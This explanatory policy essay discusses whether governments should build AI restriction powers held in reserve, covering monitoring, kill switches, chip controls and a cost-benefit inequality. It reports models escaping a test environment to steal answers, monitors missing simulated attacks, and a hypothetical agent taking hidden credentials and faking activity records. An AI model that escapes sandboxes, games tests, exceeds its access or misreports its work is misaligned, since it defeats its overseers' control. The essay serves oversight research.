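# Dormant AI enforcement capacity as common ground for optimists and pessimists about AI risk

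## The dispute over AI risk and the idea of powers held in reserve

Researchers and policymakers disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, and therefore about whether anyone should slow its development. One proposal that tries to avoid this dispute is for governments to build the means to slow or stop AI now, but use them only if stated conditions are met. A homeowner who thinks a fire is unlikely still buys insurance. Similarly, someone who doubts that AI is dangerous could accept powers to restrain it that would go unused unless that doubt proved wrong.

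Pessimists in this debate think catastrophe from AI is likely enough to justify strong measures. Optimists, or sceptics, think it is unlikely because they expect that progress will be gradual or that ordinary defences will be enough.

Events in 2026 made the question pressing. By May, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its own systems, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test they were taking (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no laboratory could responsibly keep building larger systems at full speed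 for much longer, Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). At the end of November Anthropic announced that it was delaying training of its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

### What pessimists fear

Pessimists worry that people will lose control of an AI system, or that someone will deliberately use one to do great harm.

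The usual account of how people could lose control of AI involves recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor, the successor does the same, and the speed of progress comes to depend on computing power instead of human researchers. If the first system is slightly misaligned, it will occasionally behave in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic describes how such faults, which are rare in present models, could become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation until nobody is in control. On the evidence it had in June 2026, however, the company thought it more likely that AI would take over most of the research work while people continued to choose the direction.

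Misuse needs no such chain of events, since a person with a capable model might attack computer networks or try to make a biological weapon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), holds that the risks of misuse and loss of control are not fixed. Whether a model will help with a cyberattack depends on its developer's safeguards, and whether people keep control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it and how well anyone can inspect its internal workings.

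Both dangers are a matter for governments because they may arrive faster than a state can prepare for them. A state that wants to oversee advanced AI needs staff who understand it, secure ways to test it and legal authority that can adapt. Winter and Bullock (2026) estimate in *Radical Optionality* that building this capacity takes years. They argue that if the work begins only once the danger is unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. Developers also do not always know at first what a new model can do.

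People who share the worry disagree about what to do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt the advance of dangerous capabilities but leave today's safe applications in use. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, and expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei considers a stop both infeasible and undesirable, and prefers pacing, which means deliberately moderating the speed of work on frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) without necessarily stopping it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, thinks that using the word "pacing" instead of "pause" or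 "shutdown" helped more than 1,200 employees of AI companies agree on a letter in July asking the US government to support work on the necessary tools.

### Why sceptics doubt it

The most widely read statement of the sceptical position is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually. On this normal-technology view, there are two main reasons for calm.

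One is slow diffusion. A new capability in a laboratory changes little until companies turn it into products and organisations rearrange their work around them, which took decades with earlier general-purpose technologies. The other is that ordinary defences work against an attack whether or not AI was involved. A mail filter can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. A supplier that screens its orders for dangerous biological material obstructs a terrorist just as much whether the instructions came from a chatbot or a library.

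Slow diffusion does little against misuse, however. A criminal can use a capable model without first reorganising a company, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Against attackers, their case rests on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm from any source. They also say that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the US government has so far done little to change this. Their claim that ordinary defences can suffice is therefore mostly about defences that governments could build, and is much weaker as a description of those they already have.

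Other sceptics dispute the pessimists' starting point. In *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), the Internet Governance Project disputes that self-improvement in software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If the project is right, there may be no emergency of this kind to prepare for.

### Why the two camps deadlock

On most policy questions, people who disagree about the size of a risk can compromise. Compromise is harder on AI risk because each camp's favoured remedy worsens the danger that the other camp is worried about.

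Pessimists tend to favour nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain dangerous AI capabilities, for example through developer licences and export controls on advanced chips. If only a handful of companies can build the most powerful systems, governments can watch them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this concentrates power and creates a single point of failure, since a flaw in one dominant model would expose every product that relies on it. They would rather spread capable AI widely, including through open-weight models, so that defenders have it too. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, and pessimists object mainly because the developer cannot recall it.

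Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude that compromise between the camps is "unlikely to work". They make an exception for measures that help under either view, such as requiring companies to be open about their systems. Weaker nonproliferation measures do not qualify, because they would still concentrate the market and might not contain the systems pessimists fear.

Better estimates of the risk might not settle the dispute. Car insurers can use records of past accidents, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Sceptics can reasonably refuse to give up freedoms based on such estimates. It is also reasonable for pessimists to want action before better estimates exist, since the evidence might be the disaster itself.

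In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety requirements on AI models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Narayanan and Kapoor trace the emergence of an organised sceptical camp largely to the fight over that bill. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, though, many of the scholars and campaigners who opposed it objected that the state was overstepping its authority on the basis of premises they did not share. Winter and Bullock point out a separate problem with the bill's cost threshold. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million, which shows that rules written early can miss their target even when the concern behind them is sound.

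The companies cannot resolve the matter by restraining themselves either. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma because all the laboratories might be safer if they slowed together, but one that slows alone loses ground to its rivals. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too, but it thinks a pause by one company would mainly change which company is in front.

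### Building the means without using them

The dispute over restrictions treats two decisions as one, whether to build the means of restricting AI and whether to use them. The proposed solution is to make these decisions separately. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid overregulation for now while acquiring the ability to regulate competently "when and if" the need becomes clear. Anthropic likewise asks that the world have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced work.

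To accept a restriction today, a sceptic has to believe that AI is already dangerous enough to justify it, or very soon will be. Accepting a reserve power requires only the belief that this might happen, and that a government would then do better with tools prepared in advance than with improvised ones. Leading sceptics grant that their forecast has limits. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor joined three forecasters who expect much faster change, and all five agreed that AI able to do virtually everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it came into use within the next decade. They still disagree about whether it will, and a power that takes effect only under a set condition is meant for people who disagree in this way.

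The whole arrangement is a dormant capacity, a set of legal, technical and institutional means to restrict AI that governments build in advance and use only under stated conditions. It works somewhat like a fire service. Smoke detectors and building inspectors work every day, because a crew that hears of a fire too late is of little use, but the engines stay in the station until an alarm comes in. The town pays for the engines even in quiet years, and residents put up with inspectors in their buildings.

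The detectors and inspections correspond to the monitoring layer, which gathers information through company reports, audits and records of where advanced chips are. This layer has to run all the time. The engines correspond to the restricting layer, which slows, blocks or shuts down AI work, and only this layer can stay unused. Many plans for both layers focus on the specialised chips that advanced AI requires. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) covers ways to monitor what these chips are doing and ways to restrict AI work by switching them off. A single device might do both, so the layers are harder to separate in practice.

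The alarm corresponds to the trigger, the stated condition under which a government may use the restricting layer. The comparison is weaker here, because neighbours rarely argue about whether a house is on fire, whereas pessimists and sceptics could disagree about whether the same test results from a new model met the condition. Anthropic therefore says that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides.

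The standing cost corresponds to what the town pays in quiet years. For AI, it includes the money spent and the liberty and security lost while nobody is using the capacity to restrict anything. The money may matter least, since the monitoring layer requires companies to hand over sensitive information and an intruder might find the off switch in a chip. Another risk is wrongful use, where the capacity is used when it is not needed or for a purpose it was not built for, as when fire hoses have been used to disperse demonstrators.

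How much a sceptic would have to accept depends heavily on the proposal. Winter and Bullock mainly propose reporting duties, audits, whistleblower protection and more expertise inside government. They deliberately leave out a large expansion of emergency powers because of the danger that a government would abuse them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes an "Off Switch" that could shut down dangerous projects worldwide and sustain a moratorium, possibly for decades. It, too, seeks support from people who doubt that AI will escape control, arguing that the same machinery would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. Both proposals prepare now for action later, but a sceptic could consistently welcome the audits and refuse the Off Switch.

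The proposal therefore depends on whether a dormant capacity is a small burden, counting both the cost of maintaining it and the risk of wrongful use. It also depends on whether sceptics can accept it while remaining sceptics.

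## What would be built in advance and which parts would already be running

The cheapest plan for a dormant capacity consists mostly of reporting, testing and hiring, while the most expensive would move nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips into monitored buildings. Another proposal, between these two in cost, is for governments to practise slowing AI development on a small scale now so that they can do it well later.

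### Preparing to regulate, with no power to halt

Winter and Bullock's plan is among the less expensive ones, and it starts with information. Transparency requirements would have companies publish facts about their models, and reporting requirements would have them send a government agency the details that are too sensitive to publish.

Parts of this system are already running. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish their policies for handling catastrophic risks. The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act is more detailed and calls for a separate safety report on each model. Companies sometimes have to send these documents to a regulator, the European AI Office. In the United States, the Biden administration proposed a federal rule that would have required developers to report their safety test results and their precautions against theft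 to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Winter and Bullock estimated the burden at roughly one email every few months from each of about five companies. The government dropped the proposed rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

An independent or government auditor would then check whether a company's safety policies are adequate and whether the company follows them. Employees are another source of information, but SB 53 protects disclosures about catastrophic risk only when they come from staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks. Winter and Bullock want a federal law to protect anyone at a frontier company who reports a serious danger to the right agency, even if nobody has broken a law. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software flaws, many of them critical. Releasing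 a model like that without warning would probably have been legal, so a worried employee might have had no violation to report.

An agency also needs people who can interpret what it receives. Winter and Bullock would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government, more money and a permanent basis in law. Its British counterpart has roughly ten times the funding, and Winter and Bullock consider even that far too little. They also suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom officials could call on in an emergency, since companies can pay many times a government salary.

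They include security for model weights, the parameters of a trained model. Once a foreign state or a criminal group has stolen a copy, a government can no longer control who uses the model by giving orders to the developer. Winter and Bullock propose detailed federal security standards. These would be voluntary, but a company might have to meet them to win government grants or contracts.

The list also covers how to write the rules. After the trouble with SB 1047's cost threshold, Winter and Bullock would let a regulatory agency define "frontier model" and revise the definition as the technology changes. They also recommend if-then commitments, which are rules a government adopts in advance that take effect only when a stated condition occurs. Such a commitment could combine a restricting layer with its trigger, but Winter and Bullock mention the idea only as a way to keep regulation flexible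 and don't specify a condition or a restriction.

The rest of the plan would not give any official the power to stop a training run. Winter and Bullock leave out emergency powers such as an expansion of the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. A government that followed their advice would probably learn of a dangerous model sooner and understand it better, but it might still have to ask the legislature for authority to act. Nearly everything they propose would run from the first day, and they expect taxpayers to bear most of the cost.

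The US government already has some power to restrict AI and has used it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, because Anthropic has no way to check its users' nationality at scale. The article summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. Winter and Bullock's plan would improve the information behind such an order but would not settle when an official may give one.

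### Practising a slowdown

*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, proposes a more demanding approach. The project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, wants governments to have workable pacing rules before AI can fully automate writing software.

Its simplest rules concern compute, the computing power that companies divide between serving customers and developing new models. If companies had to spend all of it on serving customers, they could not train frontier models, which would amount to a pause. A milder rule might reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, because a regulator could not easily tell it from other research. A company has little reason to spend its safety allocation on improving its products if competitors can read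 the findings.

Another rule, aimed at recursive self-improvement, would let companies use AI to help with AI research only if the model had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. According to the project, people who doubt rapid self-improvement might accept this rule, since it would change little if they are right.

In the longer term, the project would prefer a ceiling on risk to a limit on compute. For example, independent assessors might have to judge that a company's work carries less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. This would reward a company for working more safely, whereas a compute limit only slows it down. The project concedes that a malicious government could abuse such a system more easily than a compute rule that applies equally to every frontier company, because outsiders would find it hard to prove that an assessor's judgement was biased.

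To enforce these rules, auditors would work inside the companies with about as much access as a privileged employee. The project wants governments to choose the auditors now, agree what they may see, and start measuring the capabilities of unreleased models. Strict pacing could then wait for a milestone the group calls Automated Coder, when companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030, and the members disagree about whether strict pacing would be worthwhile now.

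They all want a moderate pilot to start immediately, ideally one in which companies set aside 5–20% of their compute for published safety research. That restriction would be mild, but it would already be in force, so a sceptic who had agreed only to a reserve power could fairly object. The project's fallback is to build the means of checking compliance without yet enforcing anything, which better fits the idea of a dormant capacity.

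According to the project, the US government could also order a pause today with almost no preparation. If so, advance work would make domestic pacing cheaper and more effective, but isn't needed to make it possible. Preparation matters more for an agreement between countries. Without tested ways to verify what chips are doing, each country might have to switch off most of its chips for a while to reassure the others.

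### The Off Switch

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, wants to prepare for a worldwide halt to dangerous AI work. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the institute's Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher define the Off Switch as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for stopping such work on demand. It could have several settings that differ in how long a halt lasts and which activities it covers. The US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states might control it.

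Barnett and Scher expect a halt to have up to three stages. If an AI system were already causing an emergency, governments would first contain it. They would then pause frontier development for months or years while they worked out something more durable, and finally impose the long moratorium. Barnett and Scher would not be satisfied with a capacity that could only deal with the emergency. They say many people support emergency measures, and that the ability to sustain a long halt is what would make the Off Switch succeed.

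They think it "should be uncontroversial" that humanity should be able to stop AI development if it decides to. They point to the Off Switch's uses against terrorism, and say that building it would not commit anyone to shutting anything down or require agreement about how large the risks are.

This is hard to dispute as a claim about what humanity should be able to do, but it is less persuasive as a claim about infrastructure. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that AI may need more intrusive monitoring than technologies that governments have banned by treaty, because the chips used for dangerous work also have many harmless uses and inspectors may struggle to tell the two apart. A sceptic can want humanity to have the ability and still think it doesn't justify the monitoring.

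Barnett and Scher also say openly that they want the Off Switch because they believe an eventual halt is the best protection against losing control of AI. They ask for the option first because the political will for a halt does not yet exist. Their aim gives sceptics reason to ask who would decide on a halt, though it does not count against the argument, since people often want the same tool for different reasons. A sceptic might trust the capacity more if the people most eager to use it did not control it.

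Malo Bourgon, who leads the institute, told a committee of Canada's House of Commons that "building an off-switch doesn't mean it would shut down all AI development", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He used the term to mean the ability to impose "fairly strenuous restrictions" on the development, deployment and spread of very powerful general systems, should the political will exist. The restrictions would therefore not require anyone to turn off the AI that people use today.

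No detailed design exists. Barnett and Scher leave open which components need years of preparation and which a government could put in place at short notice, so nobody can yet say how much of the Off Switch would have to run before it was needed. They also list as open questions which agency should be in charge, how to balance false alarms against missed dangers, and whether a first version could operate in the United States alone.

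The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives some indication, though it describes a halt in force. They measure training runs in floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps a chip performs. Runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be illegal, and those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring. Training R1, DeepSeek's low-cost model of January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so even a run of that size would be illegal. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, since these let a developer do more with the same number of operations. An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members.

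To enforce the limits on training, the coalition would need to know where the chips are. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect universities and small companies as well as large companies. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and intelligence agencies would look for hidden ones using supply-chain records, power consumption and whistleblowers.

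A government could write the limits on training and research in advance and leave them unused, but the search for chips would have to start early. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and their colleague David Abecassis urge governments to begin international tracking soon, because it will only become harder. So the people who most want a ready Off Switch want a large part of it running well before anyone needs it.

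### Where a shutdown could act

An Off Switch would restrict the development of new models as well as the use of existing ones. Much of the public debate in 2026 has been about a narrower idea, a "kill switch" for stopping an AI system that is already doing harm. Pulling a single plug would not stop a powerful system, because it runs on many computers at once. *AI Kill Switches* (2026), by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes several levels at which someone could intervene. Each level has an "intervention owner", the person or company with technical control of the switch, who may not be the AI's developer. At every level the action can be narrow or broad, such as disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre.

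The narrowest action, taken at the application level, is to stop an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) from using other software. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, one agent or a customer's entire account. It works by blocking the credentials the agent needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). This suits a company whose own agent is misbehaving in its own systems. It fails if the agent has credentials that nobody knows about, and *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents have already acquired some without their operators' knowledge.

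A developer can block a user or withdraw a model from everyone if it notices the problem. At OpenAI, a monitoring system reads the reasoning that agents write down as they work and alerts staff to anything dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face. Monitoring has been less reliable elsewhere. Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and only eight were caught in all ten. Even a developer that detects everything on its own servers has no control over copies running elsewhere, so this method does not work for open-weight models or stolen copies.

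If the developer cannot act, a cloud provider can close the account paying for the computers, or network operators can block the computers' internet addresses. CSET's researchers list blocking addresses among the ways to stop a criminal misusing a commercial model. Isolating a whole facility is much harder. Colgan and colleagues point out that officials would have to reach many private companies, that one missed connection could be enough for the AI, and that the legal powers to compel those companies are unsuitable or untested.

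**The data centre.** An operator can switch off the machines whatever model is running on them. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since someone can simply unplug a cable. However, an operator may be unwilling or out of reach, and a court order takes time. Cutting the electricity from outside is a poor substitute. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could cut the power both quickly and lawfully. They add that in two recent cases, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Shutting down a data centre also interrupts other customers whose work runs there.

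Designers could also build the control into the chip. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would need a valid "operating license" to work. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, describes to Hall a similar scheme in which every data-centre chip must receive a message from the authorities each minute or stop running. A hardware pause proposed by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also depends on regular permission. These controls would work against both training and use, regardless of who has the model, but they would not affect older chips that lack the feature.

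Colgan and colleagues illustrate how several levels might fail together. In their hypothetical case, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, creates new credentials for itself and sends the firm false activity records. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent, the firm sees nothing wrong, and nobody has a complete list of the credentials to revoke. The remaining option is to stop the agent at the data centre, which requires someone to identify the right one and persuade or compel its operator to act.

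If the agent had copied itself to many places, even that might not be enough. Vermeer thinks a global shutdown would be "almost impossible". Barnett, Scher and Abecassis also doubt that a system could be stopped once it had spread across personal computers. They suggest research into last resorts such as shutting down parts of the electricity grid or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, but say it is unclear whether any method would work.

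CSET's researchers say that an official with the legal power to order a shutdown would also need to know where the incident is coming from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that action and how to contact them. Someone would then have to check that the action worked. Officials could prepare some of this information in advance by keeping an up-to-date list of data centres and emergency contacts, but they could only locate the incident by monitoring while it happens.

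The levels also differ in how useful they are for a dormant capacity. Blocking an agent's credentials or withdrawing a model may end an incident, but neither stops a laboratory from training the next model. A government that wanted to pause frontier development would have to act mainly on data centres and chips, or place auditors inside the companies.

### Which parts can rest

Monitoring of chips is still patchy. The US government has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 there in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in November 2026, would require some way of checking where exported chips are, such as inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially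 infeasible", but a congressman who sponsors the bill says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026).

The table below sorts the main components by whether they have to run in quiet years. The readiness grades come from *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (July 2025). "High" means no technological obstacle remains, "medium" means real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means there is no working prototype or important details are undecided. The grades don't cover whether a government has the legal power or political support.

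| Component | Always running or able to rest | Technical readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports on model capabilities | Always running | High |
| Outside evaluations of models | Always running | High |
| Auditors inside companies | Always running | Medium |
| Whistleblower protection | Always running | High |
| Records of chip shipments | Always running | High |
| Location checks built into chips | Always running | Low |
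| Inspections of data centres | Always running | High |
| Security for model weights | Always running | Medium |
| Expert staff | Permanent staff always working; a reserve corps can rest | Not graded |
| Limits on the compute used for training | Able to rest | High |
| Shutdown or restriction of data centres | Able to rest | High |
| Shutdown of chip factories | Able to rest | High |
| Chips that need regular permission to work | Always running, even when nobody is restricting anything | Low |
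| Bans on dangerous lines of research | The ban can rest; surveillance of researchers cannot | Medium |
| Limits on releasing open-weight models | Able to rest, but useless for models already released | High |

The restricting layer is the only one that can be dormant, but some of its parts don't fit that description well. A chip that needs permission every minute is always under control, even if the authorities never refuse. A limit on open-weight models might come too late if it is triggered by a danger that people discover only after the models are released.

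Most of the ongoing burden therefore comes from the monitoring layer, and its size depends on what the restricting layer is for. To withdraw one company's model, a government needs some evidence about that model and a way to reach the company. To halt training everywhere, it needs to know beforehand where the chips are, including those whose owners want to hide them. Accepting a global Off Switch means accepting the inspections and chip records that make it work, even on the understanding that nobody would press it.

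## Whether the insurance argument holds for someone who doubts the risk

Whether a sceptic should accept a dormant capacity as a kind of insurance depends on a few quantities. Writing them as a formula makes it clearer which matter most.

### The argument as an inequality

Building a dormant capacity is worthwhile if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *K* + *w* × *H*

The left side is the expected benefit. In it, *p* is the chance that restricting AI proves necessary, and *s* is how much preparation raises the chance of success, since a prepared government might still fail and an unprepared one might manage by improvising. *L* is the loss that a successful restriction would avoid, minus the losses the restriction itself would cause, such as economic growth and medical advances forgone during a pause.

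On the right side, *K* is the cost of building and maintaining the capacity, *w* is the chance that it is used wrongfully, and *H* is the harm that wrongful use would do. The last two terms make the capacity more like a sprinkler system than home insurance, because a sprinkler system can go off when there is no fire and ruin the furniture.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that *L* is $50 trillion, *s* is 0.2 and *K* is $5 billion. A pessimist who puts *p* at 10% expects a benefit of 0.1 × 0.2 × $50 trillion, or $1 trillion. A sceptic who puts it at 0.1% expects $10 billion. Both benefits exceed the $5 billion cost, so both people should build the capacity even though their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred.

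That calculation leaves out wrongful use. A 1% chance of wrongful use causing $1 trillion in harm would add $10 billion to the expected cost, bringing the total to $15 billion. The pessimist should still accept that cost, but the sceptic should refuse it.

| | Pessimist (*p* = 10%) | Sceptic (*p* = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| Cost without wrongful use | $5 billion | $5 billion |
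| Cost with a 1% chance of wrongful use | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Chance of wrongful use at which building only breaks even | 99.5% | 0.5% |

The last row shows why the two camps can talk past each other. The pessimist should build the enforcement capacity almost regardless of how likely abuse is, and may find that question a distraction. The sceptic's decision depends entirely on whether the chance of abuse is above or below one in 200.

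Building the capacity more cheaply would not help much. Even if it cost nothing to build, a sceptic who expected a 1% chance of wrongful use would only break even. If ongoing inspections and reports deprived companies and citizens of confidentiality and freedom worth another $5 billion, that loss would eliminate the sceptic's entire gain but barely reduce the pessimist's, even if nobody ever misused the capacity.

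A sceptic may also disagree about terms other than *p*. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that rivals can match the most advanced models within months because the core techniques are well known. Someone who agrees with them might put *s* at 0.02 instead of 0.2, since restrictions would seldom hold for long. The sceptic's expected benefit would then be $1 billion, less than the cost of building the capacity. An optimist who expects enormous gains from AI would set *L* lower, because a pause would delay those gains.

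### Spending that will probably achieve nothing

Winter and Bullock argue that preparation is worth far more than its price. They want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open. They argue that a 5% chance of some benefit would justify a measure's cost "a thousand times over in expectation", even if there is a 95% chance that the money is wasted.

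A thousandfold return is hard to defend. For a $5 billion programme with a 5% chance of working to return that much on average, it would have to bring benefits of $100 trillion if it worked, or 20,000 times its cost. That is a lot to expect from "some positive impact". But to break even, the programme would only have to bring benefits of $100 billion if it worked, and it could plausibly do that by slightly improving the handling of something as important as the Industrial Revolution.

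The 5% figure applies only if transformative AI has a reasonable chance of happening. Winter and Bullock assume "a real possibility" of it within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A sceptic who puts that possibility at 1% would multiply it by 5% and get a one-in-2,000 chance that the money does any good. The same $5 billion programme would then have to be worth $10 trillion if it worked.

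Some opponents of regulation accept the assumption or something close to it. Dean Ball, who opposed California's SB 1047, expects AI to surpass human abilities within 20 years, according to an interview by Robert Wiblin. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, might accept the scale of the change but doubt that it will come so soon. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) says that "even a small chance" of such systems is enough, and does not try to persuade people who are certain that the predictions are hype.

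The other assumption is that the measures would have a negligible effect on innovation. This matters because money spent on a measure that does harm is worse than "wasted." If a measure had a 5% chance of helping and a 95% chance of holding back useful technology, the 5% chance alone would not justify it. Winter and Bullock accept this, and would ignore the financial cost of a realistic measure but remain wary of counterproductive ones.

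Sceptics disagree among themselves about this assumption. Kapoor and Narayanan accept transparency and auditing. Ball backed SB 53, a transparency law, after new reasoning models impressed him. The companies that the Biden administration's reporting rule would have covered did not object to its basic idea. However, Loesel (2026) recounts in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that President Trump called the duty to share safety test results a threat to innovation and one of his predecessor's most "radical practices".

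Free-market groups object to even milder measures. In June 2026 the White House announced a voluntary testing scheme for companies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute welcomed the rejection of formal licensing, but warned in *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* of signs in the order that the government would play a growing role in deciding which models count as frontier models. Someone who thinks a testing scheme will probably grow into a licensing system would count the drawbacks of licensing against it from the start.

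The cost of rules can grow. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* cites an estimate that differing state privacy laws would cost American companies more than $1 trillion over a decade, with at least $200 billion falling on small businesses. Those laws apply to a vast number of companies, whereas Winter and Bullock's reporting duty would cover about five. The estimate is therefore poor evidence against their plan as written, but better evidence for keeping it narrow. Winter and Bullock concede that reporting duties could harm innovation if they became too onerous.

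Winter and Bullock's spending argument therefore works best for expert staff and model evaluations, whose main cost is public money and which an official would find hard to use against anyone. It does not extend to an Off Switch, whose main drawbacks for a sceptic are intrusive monitoring and the chance of wrongful use.

### Very small chances of very large losses

A sceptic may distrust the whole method of multiplying a loss by its probability, because a large enough loss can justify any precaution even when the probability is tiny. If someone regards human extinction as an infinite loss, any risk above zero makes the expected benefit of reducing it infinite, and a one-in-a-trillion risk would justify searching every building on Earth for chips.

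Some scholars defend strict precaution against catastrophe on these grounds. Winter and Bullock call the reasoning "theoretically sound" but don't think it settles much about AI. Powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so delaying it could carry a small chance of an infinite loss. Wrongful use could too, if a government used its control over AI to make itself impossible to remove. When both sides of the inequality include infinite quantities, comparing them no longer gives an answer.

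Keeping *L* finite avoids this. In the invented example, *L* is $50 trillion. If there is no chance of wrongful use, building is worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.05%, or one in 2,000. With a 1% chance of wrongful use, *p* has to be above 0.15%. Someone who thinks *p* is one in a million would expect a benefit of $10 million and should refuse to spend $5 billion. The insurance argument therefore fails, as it should, for people who are nearly certain that restriction will never be necessary.

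A harder problem is that nobody can measure *p* this precisely. A sceptic who says 0.1% may only mean "very unlikely, though I wouldn't say impossible". If they had said 0.01%, the expected benefit would have fallen from $10 billion to $1 billion and the answer would have changed, even though no evidence favours one figure over the other.

The chance of wrongful use is as uncertain as the chance of catastrophe. A pessimist who wants sceptics to take a 0.1% chance of catastrophe seriously should also take a 0.5% chance of abuse seriously. When both numbers are guesses, it makes more sense to choose measures that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates. This again favours measures that are cheap and hard to misuse.

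### The danger of an unprepared government

Even sceptics who see no danger in AI have another reason to prepare. Other people might suddenly come to believe that AI is dangerous, and a frightened government without good tools may do more damage than a prepared one.

Supporters of regulation have made this argument for some time. In 2024 Anthropic warned in *The case for targeted regulation* that delay could lead to "knee-jerk regulation" that hampers progress without preventing harm. Winter and Bullock expect a government with too little capacity could adopt "hamfisted and overly harsh regulation" once people realise that AI is about to transform society.

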